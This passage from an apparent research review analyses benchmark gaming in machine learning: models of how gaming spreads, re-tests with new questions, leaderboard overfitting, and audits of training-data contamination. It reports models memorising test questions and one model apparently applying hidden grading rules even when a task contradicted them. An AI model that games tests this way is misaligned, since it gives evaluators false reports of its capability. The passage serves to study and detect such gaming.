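The threshold x* lies between 0 and 1 only if b is positive and smaller than s, so gaming must bring some gain, but less than the sanction a lone offender would face. Gaming dies out below x*, where the sanction outweighs the gain, and spreads to everyone above it.

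With b = 1 and s = 2.5, the tipping point is 0.6. If half the groups game, the sanction is 1.25 and gaming loses 0.25. If 70 percent do, the sanction is 0.75 and gaming earns 0.25.

Suppose a reform halves the gain to 0.5, perhaps because customers start to rely less on leaderboards. The tipping point moves to 0.8, so gaming begins to decline in a field where the share of gaming groups is 0.7. Once the share is below 0.6, the reform can end and gaming will continue to decline. If the reform ends when the share is still 0.65, gaming comes back.

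The same reform fails in a field where 95 percent of groups game. The sanction there is only 0.125, so gaming still has a net benefit of 0.375. For gaming to decline there, b would have to fall below 0.125, or s would have to rise from 2.5 to more than 20. If every group games, imitation alone can't reduce gaming because there is no clean group to copy.

### Sanctions that do not weaken

If the sanction does not depend on how many groups are gaming, the net payoff is b − s at every value of x. It never changes sign, so there is no tipping point. The table shows the outcomes under four kinds of sanction when the gain is 1.

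| Sanction | Net payoff when almost no one games | Net payoff when almost everyone games | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5(1 − x), weakening | −1.5 | 1 | All clean or all gaming, with a tipping point at 0.6 |
| 2.5, constant | −1.5 | −1.5 | All clean |
| 0.5, constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | All gaming |
| 2.5x, strengthening | 1 | −1.5 | A stable mix with 40 percent gaming |

If the gain from gaming is constant, there can be two stable states only if the sanction weakens as gaming spreads. But the gain might grow if honest scores look worse the more others inflate theirs, or shrink if readers learn to discount every score.

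The direction of the effect is easy to get wrong. *Two scholarly publishing cultures?* (2024) applies an equation of the same form to open-access publishing, where ω is the share of researchers who choose it: dω/dt = ω(1 − ω)(λ − kω). The paper reports two stable states when λ is smaller than k. But if both are positive, the printed equation has only one stable state in that case, a mix at ω = λ/k, as in the last row of the table.

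A constant sanction can also be temporary. Adding a fixed penalty of 1.1 to the weakening sanction makes gaming unprofitable even when almost everyone does it. Gaming would decline slowly at first, because there would be few clean groups to copy. The extra penalty could end once the share of gaming groups fell below 0.6.

### Why a sanction might weaken

Offenders could weaken sanctions by overwhelming the people who check their work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this process for peer review in AI research. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and less demanding work aimed at getting accepted, while reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. As more authors aim for acceptance, reviewers' workload grows and superficial reviewing becomes more attractive, which rewards those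 authors.

With the illustrative numbers Liu and colleagues chose, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by writing superficial reviews once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. The field is stable both when everyone is careful and when nobody is. Journals or conferences publish the same number of papers in both states, but the papers' scientific value is 40 percent lower when nobody is careful.

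Liu and colleagues also tested a temporary bonus for careful reviewing in a field where 80 percent of authors aimed for acceptance and 80 percent of reviews were superficial. The field recovered permanently if the bonus lasted at least 43 units of model time, which do not correspond to months or years. After shorter bonuses, it slid back. In another test, authors who aimed for acceptance produced twice as many papers as the others, and the careful state was no longer stable. Making papers easier to produce can therefore undermine a field even if its reviewing was careful at first.

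### Imitation models made for benchmarks

The closest published model for benchmarks describes how people choose which benchmark to use. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025), one evaluator arrives at each step and either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. Evaluators favor popular benchmarks, but a penalty makes those with heavy recent use less attractive.

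Cebrian and colleagues found that harsher penalties did little to stop evaluators from crowding onto one benchmark, whereas adding new benchmarks spread them out, even at a rate of about one per 10,000 steps. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, so that is about one new benchmark per run, and it is hard to see how a single addition could have such a large effect. The model describes the popularity of tests and does not include developers who game them. There seems to be no published model in which developers copy benchmark gaming from one another.

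### What would have to be measured

The most informative quantity would be the loss that groups can expect from being exposed for gaming, measured in areas where gaming is rare and in areas where it is common. Researchers could estimate it from how often outsiders expose groups that game and how many users, citations or customers those groups then lose. They would also need to estimate the gain from gaming in the same units, such as the number of extra users that a few points on a leaderboard bring. If the expected loss is larger than the gain where gaming is rare and smaller where it is common, the field has two stable states. If it is larger in both areas, or smaller in both, there is only one.

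The spread of gaming would also depend on whom groups copy. If they follow the average experience of their peers, the average sanction determines what spreads. But if they copy only the leader, gaming can spread even where it does worse on average, as it did among the labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

A less direct test would compare research areas with similar rewards and rules. If there are two stable states, gaming should be common in some of these areas and rare in others, depending on their history. If there is only one, gaming should be about equally common in all of them. Either approach requires knowing how many groups in each area game benchmarks, and groups' own reports of this are unreliable.

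## Re-tests with newly written questions

A re-test can detect inflated scores without relying on what research groups say about their own methods. Researchers write new questions as similar as possible to those in an existing benchmark, then compare the same models' scores on both sets. A model whose developers tuned it to the old questions, or trained it on them, should do worse on the new ones. The first large re-tests looked for damage from test-set reuse and found surprisingly little. Re-tests of language models, whose developers choose their own training data, are less reassuring and harder to interpret.

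### How far reuse could distort a score

Even an honest score depends partly on luck, because a test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for a developer who fixes k versions of a system before seeing any scores. On a test with n questions, the probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

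2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). For a test set of 10,000 questions, ε is 1.4 percentage points for a single version, 2.3 for 1,000 versions and 3.0 for a million. A test set could therefore remain usable after a million evaluations if nobody learned anything from the scores.

In practice, developers use each score to decide what to try next. The bound then no longer applies, and the error can grow much faster, in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove this with the earlier trick of combining the higher-scoring half of many random answer sheets. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, starting with 1,000 sheets would produce a score of about 57 percent, and starting with 10,000 would produce about 71 percent, while the true accuracy stays at 50 percent.

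Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard shows a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. The luckiest of the coin flipper's 1,000 random sheets scores only about 51.6 percent, so with a margin of 0.7 points the leaderboard would show two or three new scores in all. Without the other scores, the coin flipper can't tell which sheets to keep.

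The Ladder limits the error whatever strategy a participant uses. For 10,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a worst-case error of about 16 points after 1,000 versions and 19 after a million. These guarantees are weak, but they get only slightly worse as the number of versions grows. In a simulated coin-flip attack on 4,000 questions, the Ladder's error was far below the guaranteed limit and no larger than chance would produce.

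Blum and Hardt also suggest why ordinary benchmarks might remain reliable despite reuse. Researchers who consult a test set only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule. This habit could be a protective norm, though nobody enforces it. Anyone with a copy of the test set can see the scores of failed versions, so the protection depends on researchers making little use of those scores.

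*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant submits from many accounts, the number of test questions the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that privately pool their results could weaken the Ladder in the same way.

### New photographs for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as frogs and trucks, they drew 2,000 new images from the same collection as the original images. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. They followed the original labeling instructions and, for ImageNet, hired workers through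 the same online marketplace.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent. But the order of the models hardly changed, and better models generally lost less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

so models with 90 and 95 percent on the old test would get about 79 and 88 percent on the new one.

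This pattern is evidence against test-set reuse as the main cause. Researchers had been tuning against the same images for longer by the time they built the newer models, so reuse should have inflated those models' scores the most. Their lead over older models should then have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

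They think the new images were probably a little harder for the models. To see how much the choice of images matters, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test, each with a different rule for how many workers had to agree that a photograph belonged to its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that most closely matched the original photographs' level of agreement, and by 3.2 points on a version that required at least 70 percent agreement. It rose by 2.1 points on the version made up of the photographs with the most agreement.

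All three versions contained correctly labeled images from the same source, so a seemingly minor choice can move scores by 14 points. But the experiment does not prove that such a choice affected scores in the main comparison. Workers agreed slightly more often on the matched photographs than on the originals, so by this measure the new test should have been easier.

Harder questions can also explain why the better models lost less. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula, in which a model with skill s has accuracy

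Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

on a test whose questions have average difficulty μ and variance σ². Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Raising μ lowers every score but keeps the models in order. If the quantity inside Φ falls by 0.4, a model at 95 percent drops to 89, and one at 90 percent drops to 81. Unequal drops therefore don't prove that some developers gamed the benchmark more than others.

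### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem that new questions may be harder than the old ones. Kaggle usually splits a contest's test set at random, using one part for the public scores and the other for the hidden scores that decide the winner. The two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so public scores that are higher than the hidden ones suggest that contestants fitted their entries to the public part.

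Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and hidden scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries. They looked most closely at 34 scored on plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 points, in either direction. Five contests had larger gaps, but four had very small test sets or data from only seven people, and the fifth had not properly randomized how it divided its data.

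The best entries showed slightly more overfitting. In one contest with over 24,000 entries, the top tenth scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the hidden part. In statistical tests, unusually large gaps were also more common among the top entries than among teams' first attempts. Some contestants therefore fit their entries to the public scores, but this had little effect on accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 questions as a reasonable minimum to protect against such overfitting.

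Unlike most research groups, Kaggle contestants had a reason not to overfit to public scores, because those scores did not count in the final ranking. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary tuning causes limited overfitting to a large test set, but weaker evidence about a field where public scores bring publications and customers.

A stable score also doesn't guarantee a meaningful ranking. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 200 teams and 1,785 usable entries. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder would have produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. But on the hidden data, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons.

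### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both *The Ladder* and the Kaggle study, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he concludes from the image re-tests that absolute scores change from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models largely stays the same. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

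His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible, except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This goes further than a re-test with similar photographs because it suggests that researchers had found better ways of learning from images in general.

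One possible explanation for this stability is the Ladder-like habit of looking for clear improvements on the best earlier result. Another is that the models were similar. Recht and colleagues observed that models of the then-dominant type of neural network made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. Testing two nearly identical models gives a developer little more information than testing one, so the effective number of attempts may have been far smaller than the actual number. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either explanation.

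Hardt writes that researchers long used benchmarks without working out the method behind them and "got away with it mostly by sheer luck". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* also treats the statistical case against benchmarks and the practical case for them as compatible, because the two sides use scores for different purposes. A ranking that points researchers toward better methods can be useful even if no score in it is a reliable estimate of accuracy elsewhere.

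The image re-tests show that a field can reuse its test sets heavily without ruining its rankings. But because ImageNet's training set was fixed, they can't show that researchers would have resisted training on the test set if the rules had let them choose their own data.

### New questions for language models

The question returned in a different form with language models, because contamination could now add to the effects of reuse. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes an influential early re-test that used GSM1k, a set of newly written problems modeled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that models systematically did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, by as much as 8 points for some models.

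Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. If a model solves 70 percent of problems, its scores on two independent tests of 1,000 questions will usually differ by less than 4 points. But when a study includes dozens of models, the largest gap will partly reflect luck. A consistent gap across several models from one developer would be stronger evidence than a large gap in a single model.

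Later researchers reduced the work of re-testing by rewording existing questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a test of 34 models on paraphrased questions from six benchmarks. Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A comparison of older and newer benchmarks also suggested that models may have overfitted to the older ones, possibly because the questions had entered the training data. The paper presents this as a conjecture, and six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of other differences.

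In 2026, researchers built MaxxBench by altering 89 tasks from a programming benchmark called DeepSWE so that they required different solutions. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by adding a rule that filenames must be lowercase, and adjusted the reference solutions and automatic checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two Chinese models. The score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

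Kimi remained ahead. With only 89 tasks, the small difference between the two drops is weak evidence that one model was affected more than the other. Both models may have learned the original tasks too specifically, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. The comparison included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Further tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro give more direct evidence of exposure. The researchers gave it 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark that grades answers with hidden checks, and used another AI model to search its output for grading rules that the instructions had not mentioned. Such rules appeared in 9 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 out of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 out of 66 for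 Kimi K3.

Kimi could have guessed some of these rules. One task was to write four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi listed the exact vocal ranges used in the hidden checks. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so this example alone is weak evidence. But in an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule, a behavior that harder questions would not produce.

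### Splitting a test by date

Researchers can also re-test a model without writing new questions, by sorting existing ones by publication date. A model cannot have learned a problem published after its developer finished collecting training data. If its accuracy drops sharply on these later problems, contamination is a likely cause. Sharma and Chopra cite LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding newly released problems, which allows this comparison.

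The comparison is most informative when models have different cutoff dates. Suppose model A's training data end in December 2025 and model B's end in June 2026, and their scores are as follows:

| Problems published | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | 60 | 60 |
| January to June 2026 | 45 | 60 |
| July to December 2026 | 45 | 45 |

In this invented example, each model's accuracy falls at its own cutoff, which suggests that exposure to the problems raised the earlier scores. If both models had dropped to 45 in January 2026, the likely explanation would be that the newer problems were harder. Testing only model A could not distinguish these explanations, because its column is the same in both cases.

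Date splits have weaknesses too. Many developers do not disclose exactly when their training data end, and they may continue to train a model long after its main training run. A problem published last week may closely resemble one from ten years ago. Date splits also fail to detect most training on the test task, because training on similar problems can raise scores on both old and new questions.

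### Why honest models can lose points

A falling score is evidence of gaming only to the extent that other causes, such as harder questions, are unlikely. Sharma and Chopra gave models 80 programming problems to solve in ordinary programming languages and in five deliberately obscure ones, including one with only eight commands and one that arranges instructions on a grid. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in the obscure languages was 11 percent.

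The problems were the same, and six test cases checked each solution in every language. The models lost almost 90 points because the languages were unfamiliar and hard to write in. Contamination might have contributed to the Python scores, but the drop can be explained without it. A re-test that changes a benchmark's format as well as its questions could produce a smaller drop for the same reason.

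Sharma and Chopra cite research in which just shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13 percent. A model might have memorized that the answer to a particular question is C, or it might handle some arrangements of options better than others, and the size of the drop doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Errors in the old benchmark can also distort its comparison with a re-test. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists wrong reference answers and contamination among the reasons that coding scores can mislead. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Suppose 8 percent of a test's reference answers are wrong. A model that can solve 90 percent of the problems would score about 83 percent, and its score would rise on a corrected re-test. A model that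 had memorized the wrong answers would lose points on the re-test. If a model had gamed the old test but could also solve most of its problems, these gains and losses could offset each other and leave its score unchanged.

Testing people on both versions can help identify harder questions. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and found that people did about as well on the original images as on the new images that were most difficult for the models. The new images may have been harder only for the models. Human scores are not enough to determine whether a benchmark was gamed, because a model developed without gaming may also have weaknesses that people do not share.

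Comparing many models helps distinguish gaming from harder questions, as long as the models did not all game the benchmark equally. In the contamination game described earlier, every developer contaminates to the same degree, so a re-test would find similar drops for all models, much as if the new questions were harder. Re-tests are therefore least able to detect gaming when it is universal, which is the case that matters most for the idea of an equilibrium. Researchers can address this by including a model whose training data they have checked for the old questions.

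### Do rankings survive free training data?

In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems that had no published answers to memorize. This shows real progress, but it doesn't show that any particular table of scores is accurate or that language-model rankings are as reliable as those from the ImageNet years. The experiment with paraphrased questions suggests that the rankings are fairly stable. But paraphrasing keeps the subject and format of each question, so a group that trained heavily on similar questions would keep most of its advantage.

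Hardt himself doubts that the stability carries over, for two reasons. A weaker model may have had more practice for the test. Leaderboards also now often combine many tasks, and adding weak models to one can change the order of the strongest. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tests. Model A beats B on the first two and B beats A on the third, so A leads. If two weaker models join and beat A, but not B, on the third test, A's places become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

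*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that benchmarks give contradictory model rankings even when they are meant to measure similar skills, and cites work that attributes the contradictions to training on the test task. On ImageNet, by contrast, the better models also tended to do better on other image datasets.

Contamination can change a ranking directly if some developers' models have seen many more test questions than others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives results for four base models, from Baidu (ERNIE), Xiaomi (MiMo), Tencent (Hy3) and DeepSeek. The researchers averaged each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, then recalculated the averages, giving zero credit for every question the model had reproduced in full, along with its answer, without being shown it. The last column below shows a further calculation that restores two-thirds of the lost points.

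| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions score zero | Two-thirds of lost points restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked questions earn nothing, but this scoring is too harsh because it assumes ERNIE could not have solved any of them without having seen them. Its score on the programming test HumanEval drops from 100 to under 4 percent, and a competent model could surely solve more than that. If all four models would have earned two-thirds of their lost points without seeing the questions, ERNIE would still be narrowly first. Its large lead is clearly unreliable, but only new questions could establish its proper rank.

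The differences between the four models also bear on whether gaming is every developer's best reply. The contamination game predicts equal contamination among developers with the same incentives, yet ERNIE lost 16.6 points and Hy3 only 1.3. Either the companies face different incentives, or some are more careful than assumed in the game. The low figures do not prove that a developer avoided gaming, because the researchers counted only exact reproductions, not paraphrases. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points in this comparison, but its later V4.1 Flash lost 13.3 on the altered programming tasks.

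## Searches of training data for test questions

A model can score lower on new questions for reasons other than having trained on the old ones, so researchers also search the training data for the old questions. When developers keep the data secret, researchers have to infer its contents from the model's behavior, which is much less reliable.

### Matching word sequences

The most common method is to search for long runs of identical text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, describes a scan of the models' training data for any eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in a benchmark question. The developers extended each match as far as the text stayed identical and deleted documents that overlapped too much. The paper reports that contamination was rare, but adds that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

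In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of text. They cut each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the question as leaked if at least 80 percent of the pieces appeared in the data. The table shows the percentage of leaked questions for six of the 24 benchmarks they checked. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are public training datasets with text up to 2020 and 2022, respectively.

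| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In DCLM-baseline, 83 percent of the leaked questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Some leaks came from blogs and papers that quoted a question as an example, and others came from online quizzes that reused benchmark questions. Some MMLU questions match material that was online anyway. The SQuAD figure is misleading because Xu and colleagues searched for the reading passages rather than the questions, and the passages come from Wikipedia.

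Other audits report far lower numbers, partly because they count different things. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for runs of 13 words that found matches for fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions in nine of twelve benchmarks. But the search covered at most a million documents from each dataset, and web datasets can contain billions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) calls contamination negligible because at most 0.057 percent of the AI-written documents in any one configuration matched a test question. But even a small share of documents can contain a large share of a benchmark's questions. In this case the share amounts to 5,991 documents, enough to hold two-fifths of MMLU if each contained a different question.

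### Reworded questions

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which training on reworded or translated test questions also inflated scores. They note that searches for overlapping text can miss reworded questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. They converted test questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A language model then judged, for the closest matches, whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item.

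Researchers searching training data found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. They also ran the filters that several developers have described using, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate was an ordinary function that does so, which any large collection of code contains many times. The CodeForces figure depends on how many matches the judge examined, which was up to 500 per problem. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, but some errors probably remained. Counting only the closest match for each problem gives 28 percent.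 Other errors lowered the count, since the judge missed some real duplicates and the search covered only 1 percent of the text from the main training run.

Spiesberger and colleagues' most clear-cut finding, which required no judge, was that at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo's developers had decontaminated their data and were reporting ZebraLogic scores. They have since fixed the error.

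### Marker strings

Benchmark makers can help developers filter their training data by putting a marker in the test files. In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, so that developers could discard any document containing it. Many later benchmarks reused the string. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, several models can nonetheless reproduce it, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

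A model that reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on documents containing it, but those documents may be blog posts about evaluation rather than test questions. Google instead filters by the text of the questions. The post's author considers this weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. Both would prefer developers to use both methods.

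In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues propose a marker that doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. The benchmark's makers mix in items that teach a model an odd but recognizable response, much as banks hide dye packs among banknotes. If a model later gives that response, it probably trained on the test file. The method can't help with benchmarks already released without such items.

### Tests on closed models

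When the training data are secret, researchers can check whether a model has memorized the order of a test's questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) describe this check in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The order of questions in most test files is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the original order no higher probability than a random shuffle. Without contamination, the original order would be more probable than all of 99 shuffles only 1 time in 100. To get stronger evidence from less computation, the researchers split the file into 50 groups of questions, compare each group's original order with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the differences are above zero on average.

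In a trial on a small model whose training data had been seeded with ten test sets, the method detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. It found little evidence of contamination when applied to five public models and eight benchmarks. The method can detect only word-for-word copies in the original order, and it needs the model's probabilities, which major providers increasingly withhold.

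*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports a very different result from the same test, which flagged all but one model on a set of multilingual benchmarks. The order of examples in some of these files may not have been arbitrary. XQuAD, for example, has several questions about each passage, and if the file keeps them together, even a model that had never seen the file could assign the original order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected a similar problem in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

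Newer tests rely on other signs of memorization. CoDeC, for instance, first shows the model other questions from the same benchmark, which usually helps with unfamiliar material but can interfere with memorized text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other methods on models whose training data were at least partly known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 trials (60 percent), with inconclusive results counted as failures. One method compares a benchmark with similar text the model has not seen. It wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2 for training on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, possibly because a benchmark's practice and test questions differ in style or difficulty.

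Zarzecki and colleagues also found signs that Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, but not Google's Gemma 3, had trained on GSM8K. They tested for GSM8K's official practice questions, which developers are free to use, so even a correct result would show training on the test task rather than contamination.

Access is most restricted when a commercial model returns only text. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted CoDeC's idea to this setting by checking whether added context changes the model's next word. On 11 open models, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95 percent of the time. The method failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text they had very likely seen scored about the same as text from 2026. A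 strong model predicts most words correctly with or without context, so the test has little to measure. MMLU showed no sign of contamination in any of the five models, but the test is too insensitive to rule it out. Exact reproduction of questions and answers, as with ERNIE, remains much stronger evidence.

### MMLU in the training data of OLMo

Godey and colleagues searched the training data of two generations of the open model OLMo for MMLU's questions. They found exact matches in OLMo-1's data for about 1 percent of the questions, and in OLMo-2's data for 24 percent. One source was an educational website that carried much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations.

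Godey and colleagues then found that all ten models they tested were more accurate on the matched questions than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The difference was 6.2 points for OLMo-2-7B and 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. They caution that some matches are false positives, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which could come from any source. The matched questions may also be easier, or the models may have learned the relevant facts from other pages. In the social sciences, where false positives seemed more common, the advantage mostly disappeared or reversed.

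The pattern across models also casts doubt on memorization as the cause of the gap. If memorization were the cause, OLMo-2 should have an unusually large gap, because the matches come from its own training data, but its gap is in the middle of the range. The largest gap belongs to a Gaperon model that the team deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. That training presumably included both matched and unmatched questions, so it should have narrowed the gap. Godey and colleagues suggest that the model memorized the matched questions more easily because it had already been exposed to them. Even if memorization explained all of OLMo-2's gap, it would add only about 1.5 points to the model's overall MMLU score (24 percent of 6.2).

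HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text, provides somewhat better evidence. Many of its questions come from the website WikiHow, and Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 19 percent of these in OLMo-2's training data. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on the matched questions than on WikiHow questions in general, while the seven other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. The matched questions were slightly easier for all eight models, but OLMo-2's advantage on them was a few points larger.

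Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no leaked HellaSwag questions in DCLM-baseline, although OLMo-2's data include text from DCLM. Contamination rates depend on the matching rule, and theirs required most of a question to match, whereas Godey and colleagues looked only for the last sentence of the prompt followed by the correct continuation.

### A filter that favors exam questions

Developers rarely train on raw web text. Many score pages with a classifier, a model trained to recognize good text, and keep the highest-scoring ones. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), such filtering is central to several prominent datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. Godey and colleagues suspected that this filtering had contributed to the rise in leaked test questions in the training data from OLMo-1 to OLMo-2.

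In one test, researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with their solutions, among 99,965 ordinary web documents, then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The DCLM classifier, which OLMo-2's developers had used, placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent.

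The ranking matters because developers can train on only a limited amount of text. A developer who picks 5,000 of these documents at random can expect to get one or two of the 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions. One who takes the classifier's top 5,000 will get all 25, which is 20 times the number expected from a random pick. The filter therefore makes these questions a much larger share of the training data, though it adds none to the web.

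The DCLM classifier learned to separate general web text from AI-written instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. An exam question with a short worked solution resembles both the instructions and the posts. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which scores text for educational value, also ranked the benchmark questions high. Gaperon's classifier, trained to recognize accurate and clear writing, did not noticeably favor them.

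The experiment used only 35 questions, each in its own tidy document, so it may overstate the effect for questions buried in long web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also reports that the pages a quality classifier rates highest are not always the closest to benchmark text. The experiment shows that a popular filter can multiply leaked questions, but not how much of OLMo-2's increase came from filtering rather than from new data sources. Xu and colleagues found that MMLU questions were twice as common in the filtered DCLM data as in a raw crawl from 2025, but the DCLM data also span many more years.

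### Inheriting contamination

Shared filters and datasets can spread contamination much as ERNIE's public base model can. For example, a website posts exam questions with answers, and a web crawl collects the page. A classifier ranks the page near the top, and the makers of a dataset publish the filtered result. Other groups then choose among datasets by training small models on each and comparing their benchmark scores. Godey and colleagues chose two of their own datasets this way. If leaked questions give a dataset the best scores, groups will adopt it and get the questions too.

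Avoiding the popular filters may lower a model's benchmark scores. Gaperon's developers selected training data mainly for good writing, and their models scored below most others of similar size on benchmarks, although a language model acting as judge tended to rate their text higher. The developers acknowledge that other training choices may have contributed to the low scores. If the filter was the main reason, a group that gives up benchmark-friendly data while others keep using it does lose rank, as it would in a gaming equilibrium.

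When datasets share files, one case of contamination can also look like several independent ones. In an audit of scientific papers used for training, *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) reports identical matches in two datasets, Dolma and ProofPile-2. Both had repackaged the same files from a third, RedPajama. Counting contaminated datasets would have given three cases, all with the same origin.

### Prevalence, intent and copying

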